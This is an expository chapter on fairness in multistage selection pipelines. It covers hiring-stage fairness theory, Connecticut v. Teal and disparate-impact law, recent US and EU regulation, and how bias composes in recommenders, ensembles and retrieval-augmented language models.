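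Dwork and colleagues call the measure taken before hiring unconditional and the one taken after hiring conditional. The unconditional measure multiplies any difference in promotion chances by the probability of being hired, so a very selective first stage can make almost any later rule look fair. They consider the unconditional measure suitable when the stages follow each other quickly and only the final result matters, as when interviews come right after résumé screening. When promotions and bonuses come years later, employees will judge fairness by the conditional measure.

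Two employees can have equal conditional averages even when their chances of promotion are spread differently. One new employee may always have a 70% chance of promotion, while an equally qualified one has a 70% chance of joining a team where promotion is certain and a 30% chance of joining one where it is impossible. Dwork and colleagues therefore also define a distance that compares the whole spread of chances, without penalizing tiny differences such as 70% versus 71%.

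### A first stage that tolerates many later rules

The result of testing the whole pipeline as a unit would hold only for the promotion rule in force at the time. Companies change their pay policies, and the manager who sets bonuses may not know how the résumé screening worked. Dwork and colleagues instead ask the designer of the first stage to prepare for a family of later rules.

The designer needs to know, for any two people in any two teams, the largest difference in score that any rule in the family could produce. This requires much less information than a full list of the rules, and an overestimate is safe. For each pair of people, the designer sorts the teams into clusters so that no rule in the family treats the two people very differently within a cluster. If the two people are similar, the selection must give them similar probabilities of landing in each cluster, as well as similar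 chances of being selected at all. The pipeline is then individually fair, up to a constant factor, under every rule in the family.

How demanding this is depends on the family:

- If the later rule ignores teammates, any fair selection will do.
- If replacing one team member with a similar person always gives the newcomer a similar score, the selection must make the team with the replacement about as likely as the original. Fixed teams and deliberate pairing both violate this.
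- If the rule looks only at how many people of each quality level a team has, the company can fix those numbers in advance, within limits set by the metric, and choose fairly within each level.

For the family in which replacements get similar scores, Dwork and colleagues offer a simple procedure. The company gives each candidate a fair weight between 0 and 1, then flips a coin for each candidate, with that weight as the probability of heads. If at least as many candidates get heads as the team has places, it fills the places at random from that group. Otherwise, it flips all the coins again. Under mild conditions this meets even the conditional standard, but the company can't require a team with, for example, three engineers and a designer. For some families of later rules, no robust selection exists.

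Choosing a fixed number of people fairly is a simpler problem. Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues (2022) show in *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* how to do it while keeping the expected quality of the selection as high as possible. For two places and four candidates with fair scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the best solution adds 0.025 to each score, so that the selection probabilities sum to two and the gaps between candidates stay the same. But this controls only each person's chance of selection, not who is selected together, so a later rule that compares teammates could still undo the fairness.

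### Fairness at each stage or only at the end

*The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) calls a process locally fair if every stage is fair among the people who reach it, and globally fair if the final selection is fair among all applicants. For group fairness, local fairness guarantees global fairness. US courts had to choose between similar standards in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

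Local fairness implies global fairness, because the final rate is a product:

Pr(hired) = Pr(passes stage 1) × Pr(passes stage 2, given a pass in stage 1)

If both factors are equal across groups, so is the product. The two tests at the start of the section don't contradict this, because the auditor ran the interview on everyone, not just those who had passed the written test. The product can also be equal when the factors differ. If the first stage passes 40% of one group and 80% of the other, and the second passes 50% and 25% of those who remain, the process hires 20% of each group even though neither stage is fair.

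The same argument works for equal opportunity, but only if every stage uses the same definition of "qualified". Bower, Strauss and colleagues made this assumption explicit in *Fair Pipelines* (2017). They allow each stage to favour qualified minority applicants by some factor, and prove that the factors multiply if the interview stage is judged by who is qualified for the job. In their example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. Tripling the relative chances of minority applicants at either stage gives an expected 1.5 majority and 0.5 minority hires. If one stage triples their chances and the other cuts them to a third, the expected numbers are 1.8 and 0.2, the same as with no adjustment.

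In practice, a résumé screener may use its own definition of "qualified." Bower and colleagues mention applicants who could do the job but have poor résumés because no one taught them to write one. Suppose that each group has 20 people who could do the job, and that 18 of the As but only 10 of the Bs have good résumés. If the screener invites everyone with a good résumé and the interviewer then hires every invitee who can do the job, each satisfies equal opportunity by its own definition. Yet the process hires 90% of the capable As and 50% of the capable Bs, a gap that testing the screener against its own label would not reveal.

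Requiring fairness at every stage can also make the selection worse. Emelianov and colleagues measure selection quality by precision, the share of selected people who are good candidates. They define the "price of local fairness" as the best precision possible under global fairness divided by the best possible under local fairness. They prove that this ratio is at most the smaller of 1/α and 1/β, where α is the share of applicants selected at the end and β is the share who are good. If 30% of applicants are selected, the ratio is at most 3.33.

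In three standard datasets on income, criminal defendants and credit, each split artificially into two stages, the price of local fairness reached 1.6. This means that local fairness reduced precision by up to 37.5%, not the 60% given in the paper. The best globally fair process could be very unfair at the first stage, where selection rates differed by up to 60 percentage points between groups. The price was usually low when the sensitive attribute, such as sex, was available at the first stage, and higher when it was available only at the second. Without the attribute, the first stage has to select cautiously to be fair, whereas a later stage with the attribute can correct earlier imbalances.

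These figures are for an employer that knows exactly how every combination of features relates to being a good candidate, so a fairness rule cannot improve its selection. But *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) shows that when estimates are noisier for one group than for another, a fairness rule at the first stage improves the final selection if that stage passes either a small enough share of applicants or more than half of them.

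In *Multi Stage Screening*, Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022) consider an employer that can't replace its tests and can change only the probability that someone who passes or fails a test moves on. They assume that the employer knows how often qualified and unqualified members of each group pass each test, and they require equal opportunity at the end of the process. Suppose that a test passes every qualified A, 80% of qualified Bs and half of the unqualified people in both groups. The employer could give qualified As and Bs equal chances by advancing only 80% of the As who pass, or by advancing every B regardless of the result. The first option gives better precision.

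Blum and colleagues prove that requiring every stage to be fair, rather than only the final result, never lowers the highest precision the employer can reach. Emelianov and colleagues reach a different result because their employer must fill a fixed number of places, while the employer in Blum and colleagues may advance as few people as it likes. The guarantee no longer holds once the objective also includes recall, the share of qualified applicants who reach the end, and the best use of one test may then depend on all the others.

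Adjusting stages gradually is also risky, because a policy partway between two fair ones can be unfair. Suppose one policy advances half of the qualified people in both groups at the first stage and all of them at the second. Another does the same for group B but reverses the two rates for group A. Under either policy, half of the qualified people in each group reach the end. A policy halfway between them would advance 75% of qualified people in group A at each stage, or 56% overall, but only 50% of those in group B overall.

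These corrections mostly require the employer to treat the groups differently. Blum and colleagues show that a rule blind to group membership can be much less efficient, and that in some cases the only fair blind policy is to ignore all the tests. *Efficient Candidate Screening Under Multiple Tests and Implications for Fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2020) reaches a similar result for tests that are noisier for one group. If everyone takes the same number of tests and faces the same decision rule, the outcomes can't be equal. Giving members of the noisier group more tests can equalize the error rates, but those applicants have to go through a longer process to get the same job.

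## Connecticut v. Teal: whether the law tests each step or the final result

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a fair final result excuses an unfair step. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To become permanent supervisors, they first had to pass a written test, and all four failed.

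The state had given the test to 329 candidates in December 1978. On average, Black candidates scored 6.7 points lower than white candidates. The state set the pass mark at 65, apparently to narrow the gap in pass rates, but a large gap remained. The four employees sued in April 1979. More than a year later, about a month before the trial, Connecticut promoted 46 of the people who had passed. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action program, a label the state disputed.

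| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the test | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

In any staged selection, the ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios for the stages. Here, the promotions more than offset the test's effect on the final ratio. If the state had promoted Black and white candidates who passed at the same rate, about 5 of the 46 promotions would have gone to Black candidates instead of 11. But the promotions did not help the 22 Black candidates who had failed the test. At the white pass rate, only 10 would have failed.

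### The "bottom line" defence

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it also covers disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face excludes one group more than another. Once employees show such an effect, the employer must show that the rule is related to the job.

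The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures generally treat a group's pass rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The ratio for Connecticut's test was 68%, and the state didn't contest that the test had a disparate impact. It argued that it didn't have to justify the test because the "bottom line", the final promotions, favoured Black candidates. The trial court agreed, the appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court sided with the employees by five votes to four.

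Justice William Brennan's majority opinion relies on the wording of Title VII, which protects "any individual" from practices that take away employment opportunities. The opportunity here was the chance to compete for promotion, which the four employees lost when they failed the test. Brennan cited an earlier case about a company that refused to hire married women with preschool children. Women made up 75 to 80% of the people it hired for the job, but this did not excuse the rule. The ad auction that reached many women but no new mothers has the same structure.

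Under the ruling, Connecticut could still win by showing that the test measured skills a supervisor needs. Brennan also accepted that a balanced final result can help an employer show that it did not intend to discriminate.

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, objected that disparate impact is a theory about groups. The employees had used group pass rates to show that the test harmed them, so Powell thought the state should be allowed to answer with group promotion rates. He predicted that employers would abandon tests, pay for expensive studies to justify them, or hire by quota.

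Powell had a point about the theory, because the individual right that Brennan described depends on how one's group performed. If the test was unrelated to the job, it was also unfair to the 53 white candidates who failed it. Four white employees did join the suit, but under a state law requiring promotional exams to be job-related. They would have had difficulty claiming disparate impact under Title VII, because white candidates had the higher pass rate. Even so, Powell's remedy doesn't follow, because treating the candidates who passed generously is no evidence that the test accurately assessed those who failed.

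In the terms of the previous section, the dissent would have accepted global fairness, while the majority allowed employees to challenge a failure of local fairness. Under the Guidelines, which fell between these positions, federal agencies would not usually act against a single component if the whole process had no adverse impact, but a rejected candidate could still sue. The Justice Department supported Connecticut in the case, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, declined to sign the department's brief.

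### When the steps cannot be separated

In *Teal*, one step was unfair but the overall result was favourable. A pipeline with emergent bias may instead produce an unfair result even though no component looks unfair alone. Such a pipeline is harder to challenge because the Supreme Court held in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) that plaintiffs must identify the specific practice that causes a disparity.

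Congress kept this requirement when it amended Title VII in 1991, but added an exception. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k)(1)(B), plaintiffs must show that each practice they challenge causes a disparate impact. But if they can show that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The memorandum that Congress designated as the provision's legislative history gives the example of minimum height and weight requirements used together to measure strength.

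Plaintiffs rarely need the exception when every stage either passes or rejects people. An unequal final rate means at least one stage had unequal pass rates among the people who reached it. In the earlier example of a written test and an interview, the interview had unequal pass rates, so a plaintiff could challenge it. The employer might reply that the interview would pass both groups equally if everyone took it. But the law concerns what the employer's practice caused, so the people actually interviewed seem the more relevant population.

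Agents that exchange free text have no intermediate pass rates. Suppose a reader agent writes that one applicant "led a project" and that another, with the same experience, "helped with a project". The reader agent has rejected nobody, and the effect of its wording depends on the ranking agent. A plaintiff could reasonably argue that the two agents cannot be separated for analysis.

An employer could reply that software is easier to take apart than a committee. An expert can replace the reader agent with a neutral stand-in, run the same applications again and see whether the gap disappears. The test requires the saved messages and the original versions of the agents, which the employer and its vendors control. It also works poorly when the agents' effects interact. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues with Gemini 3, the joint effect of the planted biases was almost twice the sum of their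 separate effects, so almost half of it could not be assigned to any one agent. Congress did not specify whether agents count as separable when they are separate programs but their effects cannot be separated.

A different difficulty arises when agents reject the same people. In *Deconstructing Disparate Impact*, Paetzold and Willborn call screening with two or more practices "concurrence" and argue that it complicates the proof of causation. Suppose an employer requires applicants to pass two screening agents. All 100 As pass both, and the same 30 of 100 Bs fail both. Removing either agent would not help these 30 people, because the other would still reject them. Each agent could then appear not to have caused the disparity, although together they excluded 30% of Bs and no As. Analysing the two agents as one practice avoids this result.

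Adding a subjective final step does not exempt a system from disparate-impact law. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court extended disparate-impact analysis to subjective decisions, partly because an employer could otherwise protect a test from challenge by combining it with a brief interview. The same reasoning should apply to an approver agent that considers a test score along with other information.

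Treating a pipeline as one practice can also hurt plaintiffs. Brennan described Connecticut's test as a pass-fail barrier, and a chain of agents that exchange prose may have no such barrier before the final decision. If the whole chain counts as one practice and its final results are balanced, plaintiffs may have no separate step to challenge. An employer could then get something close to the bottom-line defence because of how its software is designed.

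### Federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race.

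The opinion would require plaintiffs to prove that the challenged practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. The office argued that an employer cannot justify a practice nobody has identified. This objection is reasonable when a complaint is based on totals alone, but hard to apply when an interaction between agents causes the disparity. The opinion discusses neither *Teal* nor the exception for inseparable elements.

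The office also presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. Under that standard, Connecticut could probably have defended its test without a bottom-line argument. But its promotions would now be riskier, because the office considers even neutral measures intentional discrimination if an employer adopts them to change the racial balance. In June 2026 the EEOC also rescinded its 1979 affirmative action guidelines. Since July 6, employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). An employer that corrects a biased first stage by later favouring the group it disadvantaged may therefore face claims over both stages.

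The Uniform Guidelines are also losing official support. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its own regulations on July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the agency's part of the Guidelines, effective January 2027.

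None of this repeals Title VII or overturns *Teal*. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out that the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. For now, the change mainly affects what federal agencies will enforce, which leaves more enforcement to private plaintiffs, who have less access to an employer's software. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that traditional civil rights law is one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable for automated hiring.

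### What New York and the EU make companies test

Title VII lets people challenge a practice after it has harmed them, but New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor groups people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

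This is mostly a test of each step. If a scoring tool had produced Connecticut's pass rates, the employer would have had to publish the ratio of 0.68 regardless of the later promotions. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could have kept using the tool.

The law covers tools that produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets the second condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The rules also exclude software that only translates or transcribes text. In the three-part hiring system, the ranker would probably need an audit if its ranking dominated the decision, but a résumé reader that only converts résumés into profiles might not. An audit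 based on the employer's own records would still capture some of the reader's effect, because it would use the profiles the ranker received. But an employer using a tool for the first time may rely on other employers' records, and those employers may use different résumé readers.

The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties to whole systems. It classifies AI for recruitment, promotion and dismissal as high-risk. The provider is the company that develops such a system, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. The provider must examine the system's data for possible bias, test the system before release, and explain in the technical documentation how the software components feed into one another.

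A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system has a lighter duty under Article 25. It must agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Developers of general-purpose models must also give documentation to companies that build on those models.

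This division works best when one company is clearly responsible for the whole pipeline. If an employer buys a ranker and an approver from different vendors and connects them, each vendor may have tested only its own product. The employer arguably becomes the provider of a new system if it puts the combination into service under its own name, but it may see itself as a user of two compliant products. The résumé reader could also be exempt from the high-risk rules when sold separately. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, and its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

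These duties do not yet apply to hiring systems. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The rules for hiring and other listed uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay was partly because technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The Omnibus also broadened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. Auditors need such data because they cannot measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing or estimating who belongs to them.

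### Responsibility for parts and for outcomes

Imposing legal duties at each component makes it clear who has to fix a fault. A vendor can test and repair its own ranker, but it can't test every combination of agents that customers might build. If only final results counted legally, each vendor could blame the others, and an employer could keep a useless test by compensating for it later, as Connecticut tried to do.

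System tests measure what applicants experience. They can detect interactions that no vendor would find alone, and they don't penalize a component whose apparent bias corrects a problem elsewhere, like the jobs advertiser that adjusted its bids to offset a rival's. But the final totals can be balanced even when one step excluded people for no good reason, and if the totals are unfair, they don't show which company should act.

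An employer with pass-fail stages can easily test both each stage and the final result, because it needs only records of who took part in each stage and who passed, like those behind the Connecticut table. If the hiring process uses agents that exchange free text, the employer would have to save their messages and rerun cases with one agent replaced at a time, which neither Local Law 144 nor the AI Act explicitly requires.

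## Recommenders and retrieval systems whose bias could be predicted from their parts

Rerunning a whole pipeline after every change takes a lot of resources, and for some systems it is unnecessary. In a few kinds of system, measurements of the components have predicted the bias of the whole quite accurately. One is the recommender, software that decides which books, videos or products to show a user first.

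### A ranking made by multiplying scores

A large recommender usually contains several models, often built by separate teams. One might predict whether the user will click on an item, and another how the user will rate it after clicking. The system multiplies the scores and sorts the items by the product. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, asked whether the final ranking is fair if each team makes its own model fair.

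It may not be. In their example, four books compete for places in a list:

| Author | Click score | Rating score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Ranking the books by either score alone puts one from each group in the top two places, but ranking them by the product of the scores puts both books by white authors there. Each book's two scores add up to 0.5, so their product is larger the closer they are to each other. Multiplying therefore favours books with middling scores on both.

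Wang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the combined ranking stays fair. Logarithms turn the product of the scores into a sum. The condition is that each component's log scores have the same median in both groups, and that all the distributions, including those of the sums, are symmetric. A symmetric distribution's median equals its mean, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the combined scores also have equal medians. Half of each group's items therefore land in the top half of the list. The books don't meet this condition. Their median click scores are both 0.25 on the ordinary scale, but on the log scale the midpoint is 0.20 for the non-white authors and about 0.245 for the white authors.

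In a simulation with 1,000 items per group, group A scored higher on both components and received 76% of the exposure, a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list. Wang and colleagues then repaired a component by giving each item in group B the score of the item with the same rank in group A. Repairing only one component left group A with 74% or 69% of the exposure, depending on the component, and repairing both left it with 48%.

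When group B's two scores were negatively correlated, however, repairing both still left group A with 63%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of symmetry, but a difference in spread seems a better explanation. If a high score on one component tends to come with a low score on the other, group B's products of the two scores cluster in the middle. Group A's products are more spread out, so they take most of the top places even though the medians are equal.

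### Three repairs to a working recommender

Wang and colleagues also tested a large recommender in actual use, which had one component that predicted clicks and two that predicted user satisfaction. They paired items from group A with items from group B, using only pairs in which the user had clicked one item and not the other, and checked how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. It did so in 58.6% of pairs when the clicked item came from group A and in 74.1% when it came from group B. They then simulated a repair to each component by changing its scores in stored data, without retraining.

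| Repaired component | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.62% | 74.08% | 15.5 points |
| Clicks | 64.73% | 74.08% | 9.4 points |
| First satisfaction score | 66.69% | 74.08% | 7.4 points |
| Second satisfaction score | 61.97% | 74.08% | 12.1 points |
| All three | 76.30% | 74.08% | 2.2 points, now favouring A |

The effects of the three repairs add up almost exactly. Applied separately, they raised group A's accuracy from 58.62% by 6.11, 8.07 and 3.35 points. Adding these gains together predicts an accuracy of 76.15% with all three repairs, and the measured figure was 76.30%. The biases that Wu and colleagues planted in teams of agents did not add up in this way.

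The simulation also predicted the effect of retraining. When Wang and colleagues added a fairness penalty to the training of one component at a time, gaps of 6.7 to 8.8 points remained. When they added it to all three together, the gap fell to 1.3 points.

The components of this system were mostly positively correlated, which helps because if two components put a pair of items in the same order, so does their product. But the prediction therefore depended on having every component's scores for the same items. Teams that tested their models on separate data could not have seen the correlations, and might have mistaken a system like the one in the four-book example for a fair one.

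### Ensembles of classical models

In an ensemble, several models answer the same question and a fixed rule combines their answers. The easiest rule to analyse picks one member at random for each case. The system's gap in selection rates is then the average of its members' gaps, so opposite biases offset each other and the system can't be more biased than its most biased member. For example, members with gaps of 0.10, 0.06 and −0.04 produce a system with a gap of 0.04.

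Most ensembles use other rules. Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, examined 168 ensembles, most of them from Kaggle, a website where programmers share models. When the task was to predict which Titanic passengers survived, "boosting" ensembles became fairer as they added decision trees. On German credit data, some fairness measures got worse instead.

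The depth of the trees helped predict the bias of the whole ensemble. A decision tree classifies each case through a series of questions, and in the Titanic data sex is the most informative feature, so a tree limited to one question will tend to use sex. The gap between men and women was 0.81 for ensembles with trees one question deep, 0.71 for a depth of three and 0.65 for a depth of six. The order was the same in two of the other three datasets, although the differences were much smaller. These ensembles also used different learning methods, but when Gohar and colleagues gave the methods trees of equal depth, the one that usually has the shallowest trees was mostly fairer, so depth seems to be the cause.

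In "stacking", a final model learns how to combine the answers of an ensemble's members. Gohar and colleagues inserted a second layer of members before the final model, which also shrank the gap in selection rates by 31.8% on average but reduced accuracy by 6.5%.

How an ensemble combines its models can matter as much as the models themselves. One ensemble predicted incomes with four models, including a decision tree that gave every person a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the other three give someone probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and the tree gives 1. A majority vote gives no, but averaging gives yes, because the average is 0.525. In the real ensemble, switching between these rules changed 558 of 9,049 predictions. The gap between men and women was 0.14 with averaging and 0.07 with a majority vote, but in another ensemble averaging was the fairer rule.

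Keeping all the fair members of an ensemble and removing only the unfair ones can also leave it more biased than necessary. Gohar and colleagues dropped two members that were fair on their own from a nine-member ensemble that predicted credit risk, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.203 to 0.148. An auditor who knew only each member's gap would not have expected this. To predict it, the auditor would need each member's probability for each applicant, which is enough to calculate the result of any voting rule.

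### Data preparation that adds or cancels bias

Before a model makes predictions, software usually fills in missing values, rescales columns and selects features. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) measured the effect of such steps in 37 pipelines. They removed one step at a time, retrained the model and counted the predictions that changed in each group. If a step moves a net 4% of men and 1% of women from a good credit rating to a bad one, it shifts the gap in good ratings by 3 percentage points in favour of women.

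Biswas and Rajan report that these local effects mostly matched the change in the fairness of the whole pipeline. For a single step, this is nearly arithmetic, because the net share of a group whose predictions change is the change in that group's selection rate. The combined effect of several steps is harder to predict.

Sometimes one step cancels the bias of the rest. One credit pipeline favoured men by 11.7 points without its two preparation steps and women by half a point with them. Biswas and Rajan traced the correction to the step that selected the most informative features. That step looks biased when measured alone, but removing it would make the system less fair.

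The effect of a step also depends on the model that follows. After one sampling step, a common method of rescaling columns shifted the gap by 9.5 points in favour of women with a nearest-neighbour model, but by 0.6 points in favour of men with a tree-based model. This difference makes sense because a nearest-neighbour model compares people by distance, so rescaling a column changes who counts as similar, while a tree mostly uses the order of the values. A developer can still choose steps whose measured effects offset each other, but has to measure those effects with the model the pipeline will use.

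### A search component and a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component selects documents related to a question and a language model uses them to write an answer. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) studied how the search component's bias affects the answers. The search component in the study was an embedder, a small model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that software can find the document closest to a question.

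They trained 120 versions of it, half to favour documents about women and half to favour conservative views, each to a different degree. They connected 20 versions of each kind to each of six language models, making 240 systems. Each gender question asked for one person, such as a famous athlete, who could be a man or a woman. Each political question was a choice between a liberal and a conservative statement.

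For gender, bias is the share of answers about women minus the share about men, so −1 means only men and 1 means only women. For politics, it is the conservative share minus the liberal share. The same scale applies to the documents the retriever selects.

The two components' biases were not enough to predict the system's bias. On the gender questions, Meta's Llama 8B had a bias of −0.52 without documents, and the original retriever had a bias of −0.25. Together they had a bias of −0.62, worse than either alone. On the political questions, the same model had a bias of −0.85 and the retriever −0.43, but the system's bias was −0.50, between the two.

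A pattern appeared when Kim and colleagues kept the language model fixed and varied the retriever. The system's bias R rose roughly in a straight line with the retriever's bias E:

R = s × E + L + ε

L is the language model's bias without documents, and s is the model's sensitivity, or how much the system's bias changes for each unit of change in the retriever's bias. The last term, ε, covers other influences, such as document quality.

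Two of the reported results are enough to estimate the line for Llama 8B on gender. A retriever bias of −0.25 gave a system bias of −0.62, and a retriever bias of 0.38 gave a system bias of zero. The slope is 0.62/0.63, or about 0.98, so

R ≈ 0.98 × E − 0.37

With a neutral retriever, E is zero and the predicted bias is −0.37, or about two men for every woman. The retriever has to favour women by 0.38 to balance the answers. An auditor who tested that retriever alone would probably fail it, as they would the jobs advertiser whose unequal bids offset a rival's.

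The same calculation gives rough slopes for other models:

| Questions and model | Model without documents | With original retriever | Retriever bias that gives zero | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Llama 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Gender, Llama 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Gender, Gemma 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Politics, Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
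| Politics, Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Politics, Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 |

In all three models, gender bias closely tracked the retriever's bias. Political bias did too in Llama 405B, but it hardly changed in Google's Gemma 27B. Without documents, Llama 405B was far more biased than Gemma, so a strong bias of its own doesn't make a model less sensitive to the retriever. Another model, Qwen 2 7B, was both strongly biased and insensitive on politics, so no retriever could bring its political bias to zero.

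The table also shows that L poorly predicts the bias of a system with a neutral retriever. For Llama 405B on politics, L is −0.81, but the line predicts a system bias of only −0.04 when E is zero. Kim and colleagues assign such differences to ε. The difference is probably due in part to the prompt, which included an instruction to base the answer on the document when a political question came with one. The test without documents had no such instruction.

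A better way to test the language model on its own would be to give it documents with known biases and record how its answers change. The tester can choose the documents by hand, so the test doesn't need a retriever.

Correcting the retriever in this way barely changed its search performance. On standard search tests, the versions that balanced the gender answers scored between 0.519 and 0.528, compared with 0.526 for the original. Kim and colleagues also tried picking at random from the retriever's top eight documents, but this had no noticeable effect because most of those documents were biased in the same direction.

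### Several documents at once

Kim and colleagues gave the language model one document per question, but most real systems supply several. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues had also found a linear relation for political bias with a single document. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), they extended the relation to several documents. They sorted the documents into two pools, such as liberal and conservative, and set the probability of drawing from each pool separately for every position in the list. This let them control the bias at each position without retraining the retriever.

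They then fitted a weight for each position:

R ≈ c + w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ

In 17 of 24 settings across four language models and both gender and political bias, the formula predicted the bias of combinations that had not been used to fit it. Each position had less influence as the number of documents grew. Some positions had negative weights, so a document favouring one group in such a position pushed the answers towards the other group.

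The order of the documents can therefore matter as much as their average bias. In a made-up example, three positions have weights of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, and c is zero. Documents with biases of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 give a system bias of 0.25. Reversing their order gives −0.25, although the documents' average bias is zero in both cases. An audit that reported only this average would miss the difference.

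Zhao and colleagues used the fitted weights to choose relevant documents with low predicted bias, which substantially reduced the bias of the answers in most settings. They also warn that a refusal counts as zero on this scale, so a system that refuses every question appears perfectly balanced.

### Where the predictions fail

These systems are predictable partly because their parts interact in simple ways. A recommender applies the same multiplication to every item. A retriever selects its documents before the language model writes anything, so the answer can't change the selection. Once someone has measured how strongly the language model responds to the documents, little else can make the prediction wrong, as long as the measurement conditions still hold.

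Predictions of a system's bias from its parts may not hold for extreme retrievers. Kim and colleagues varied the share of documents about each group in a small collection. The system's bias changed linearly with that share when they used the original retriever or one that balanced the answers, but not when they used a retriever trained far beyond the point of balance.

A measurement made with one language model or retriever may also be useless for another. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) reports an unfairness score, where lower is better, for several retrievers with and without a fairness filter. With the Contriever retriever, the filter lowered the score of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.431 to 0.060 but raised that of Mistral 7B from 0.356 to 0.367. With a different retriever, the same filter raised the Llama system's score from 0.167 to 0.226. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the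 first result to a customer whose own system would become less fair with the filter.

A language model can also give a slanted answer when the retrieved articles are balanced. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article for each of 1,907 questions. They then checked which facts the answers repeated, especially facts whose selection could sway a reader. The models repeated more of these from some political sides than from others. Newer and larger models were no less biased, but the side they favoured most changed between generations. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted, so small differences mean little. Still, a retriever tuned to offset one model's lean could reinforce its successor's, so developers would have to repeat the measurement after every update.

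Feedback is another problem. A click predictor learns from users' clicks, and users can click only on items the recommender has shown them. A biased ranking today can therefore change the predictor's scores next month, and a test on stored data will not reveal this. The loop may take weeks in a recommender, but language models that revise their answers after reading each other's can complete one within a single case.

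## A chain of language models that each read the last one's reasoning

When one language model reads another's reasoning, it may adopt the conclusion and pass it on to the next model. Li and colleagues tested whether a small preference grows as it moves along such a chain. Even before their study, there was only weak evidence for many researchers' assumption that agents with different perspectives will correct one another's biases. *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions* (Borah and Mihalcea, 2024), one of the works Li and colleagues cite for this assumption, found that gender bias in task assignment increased after agents interacted.

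### Seventy choices among three people

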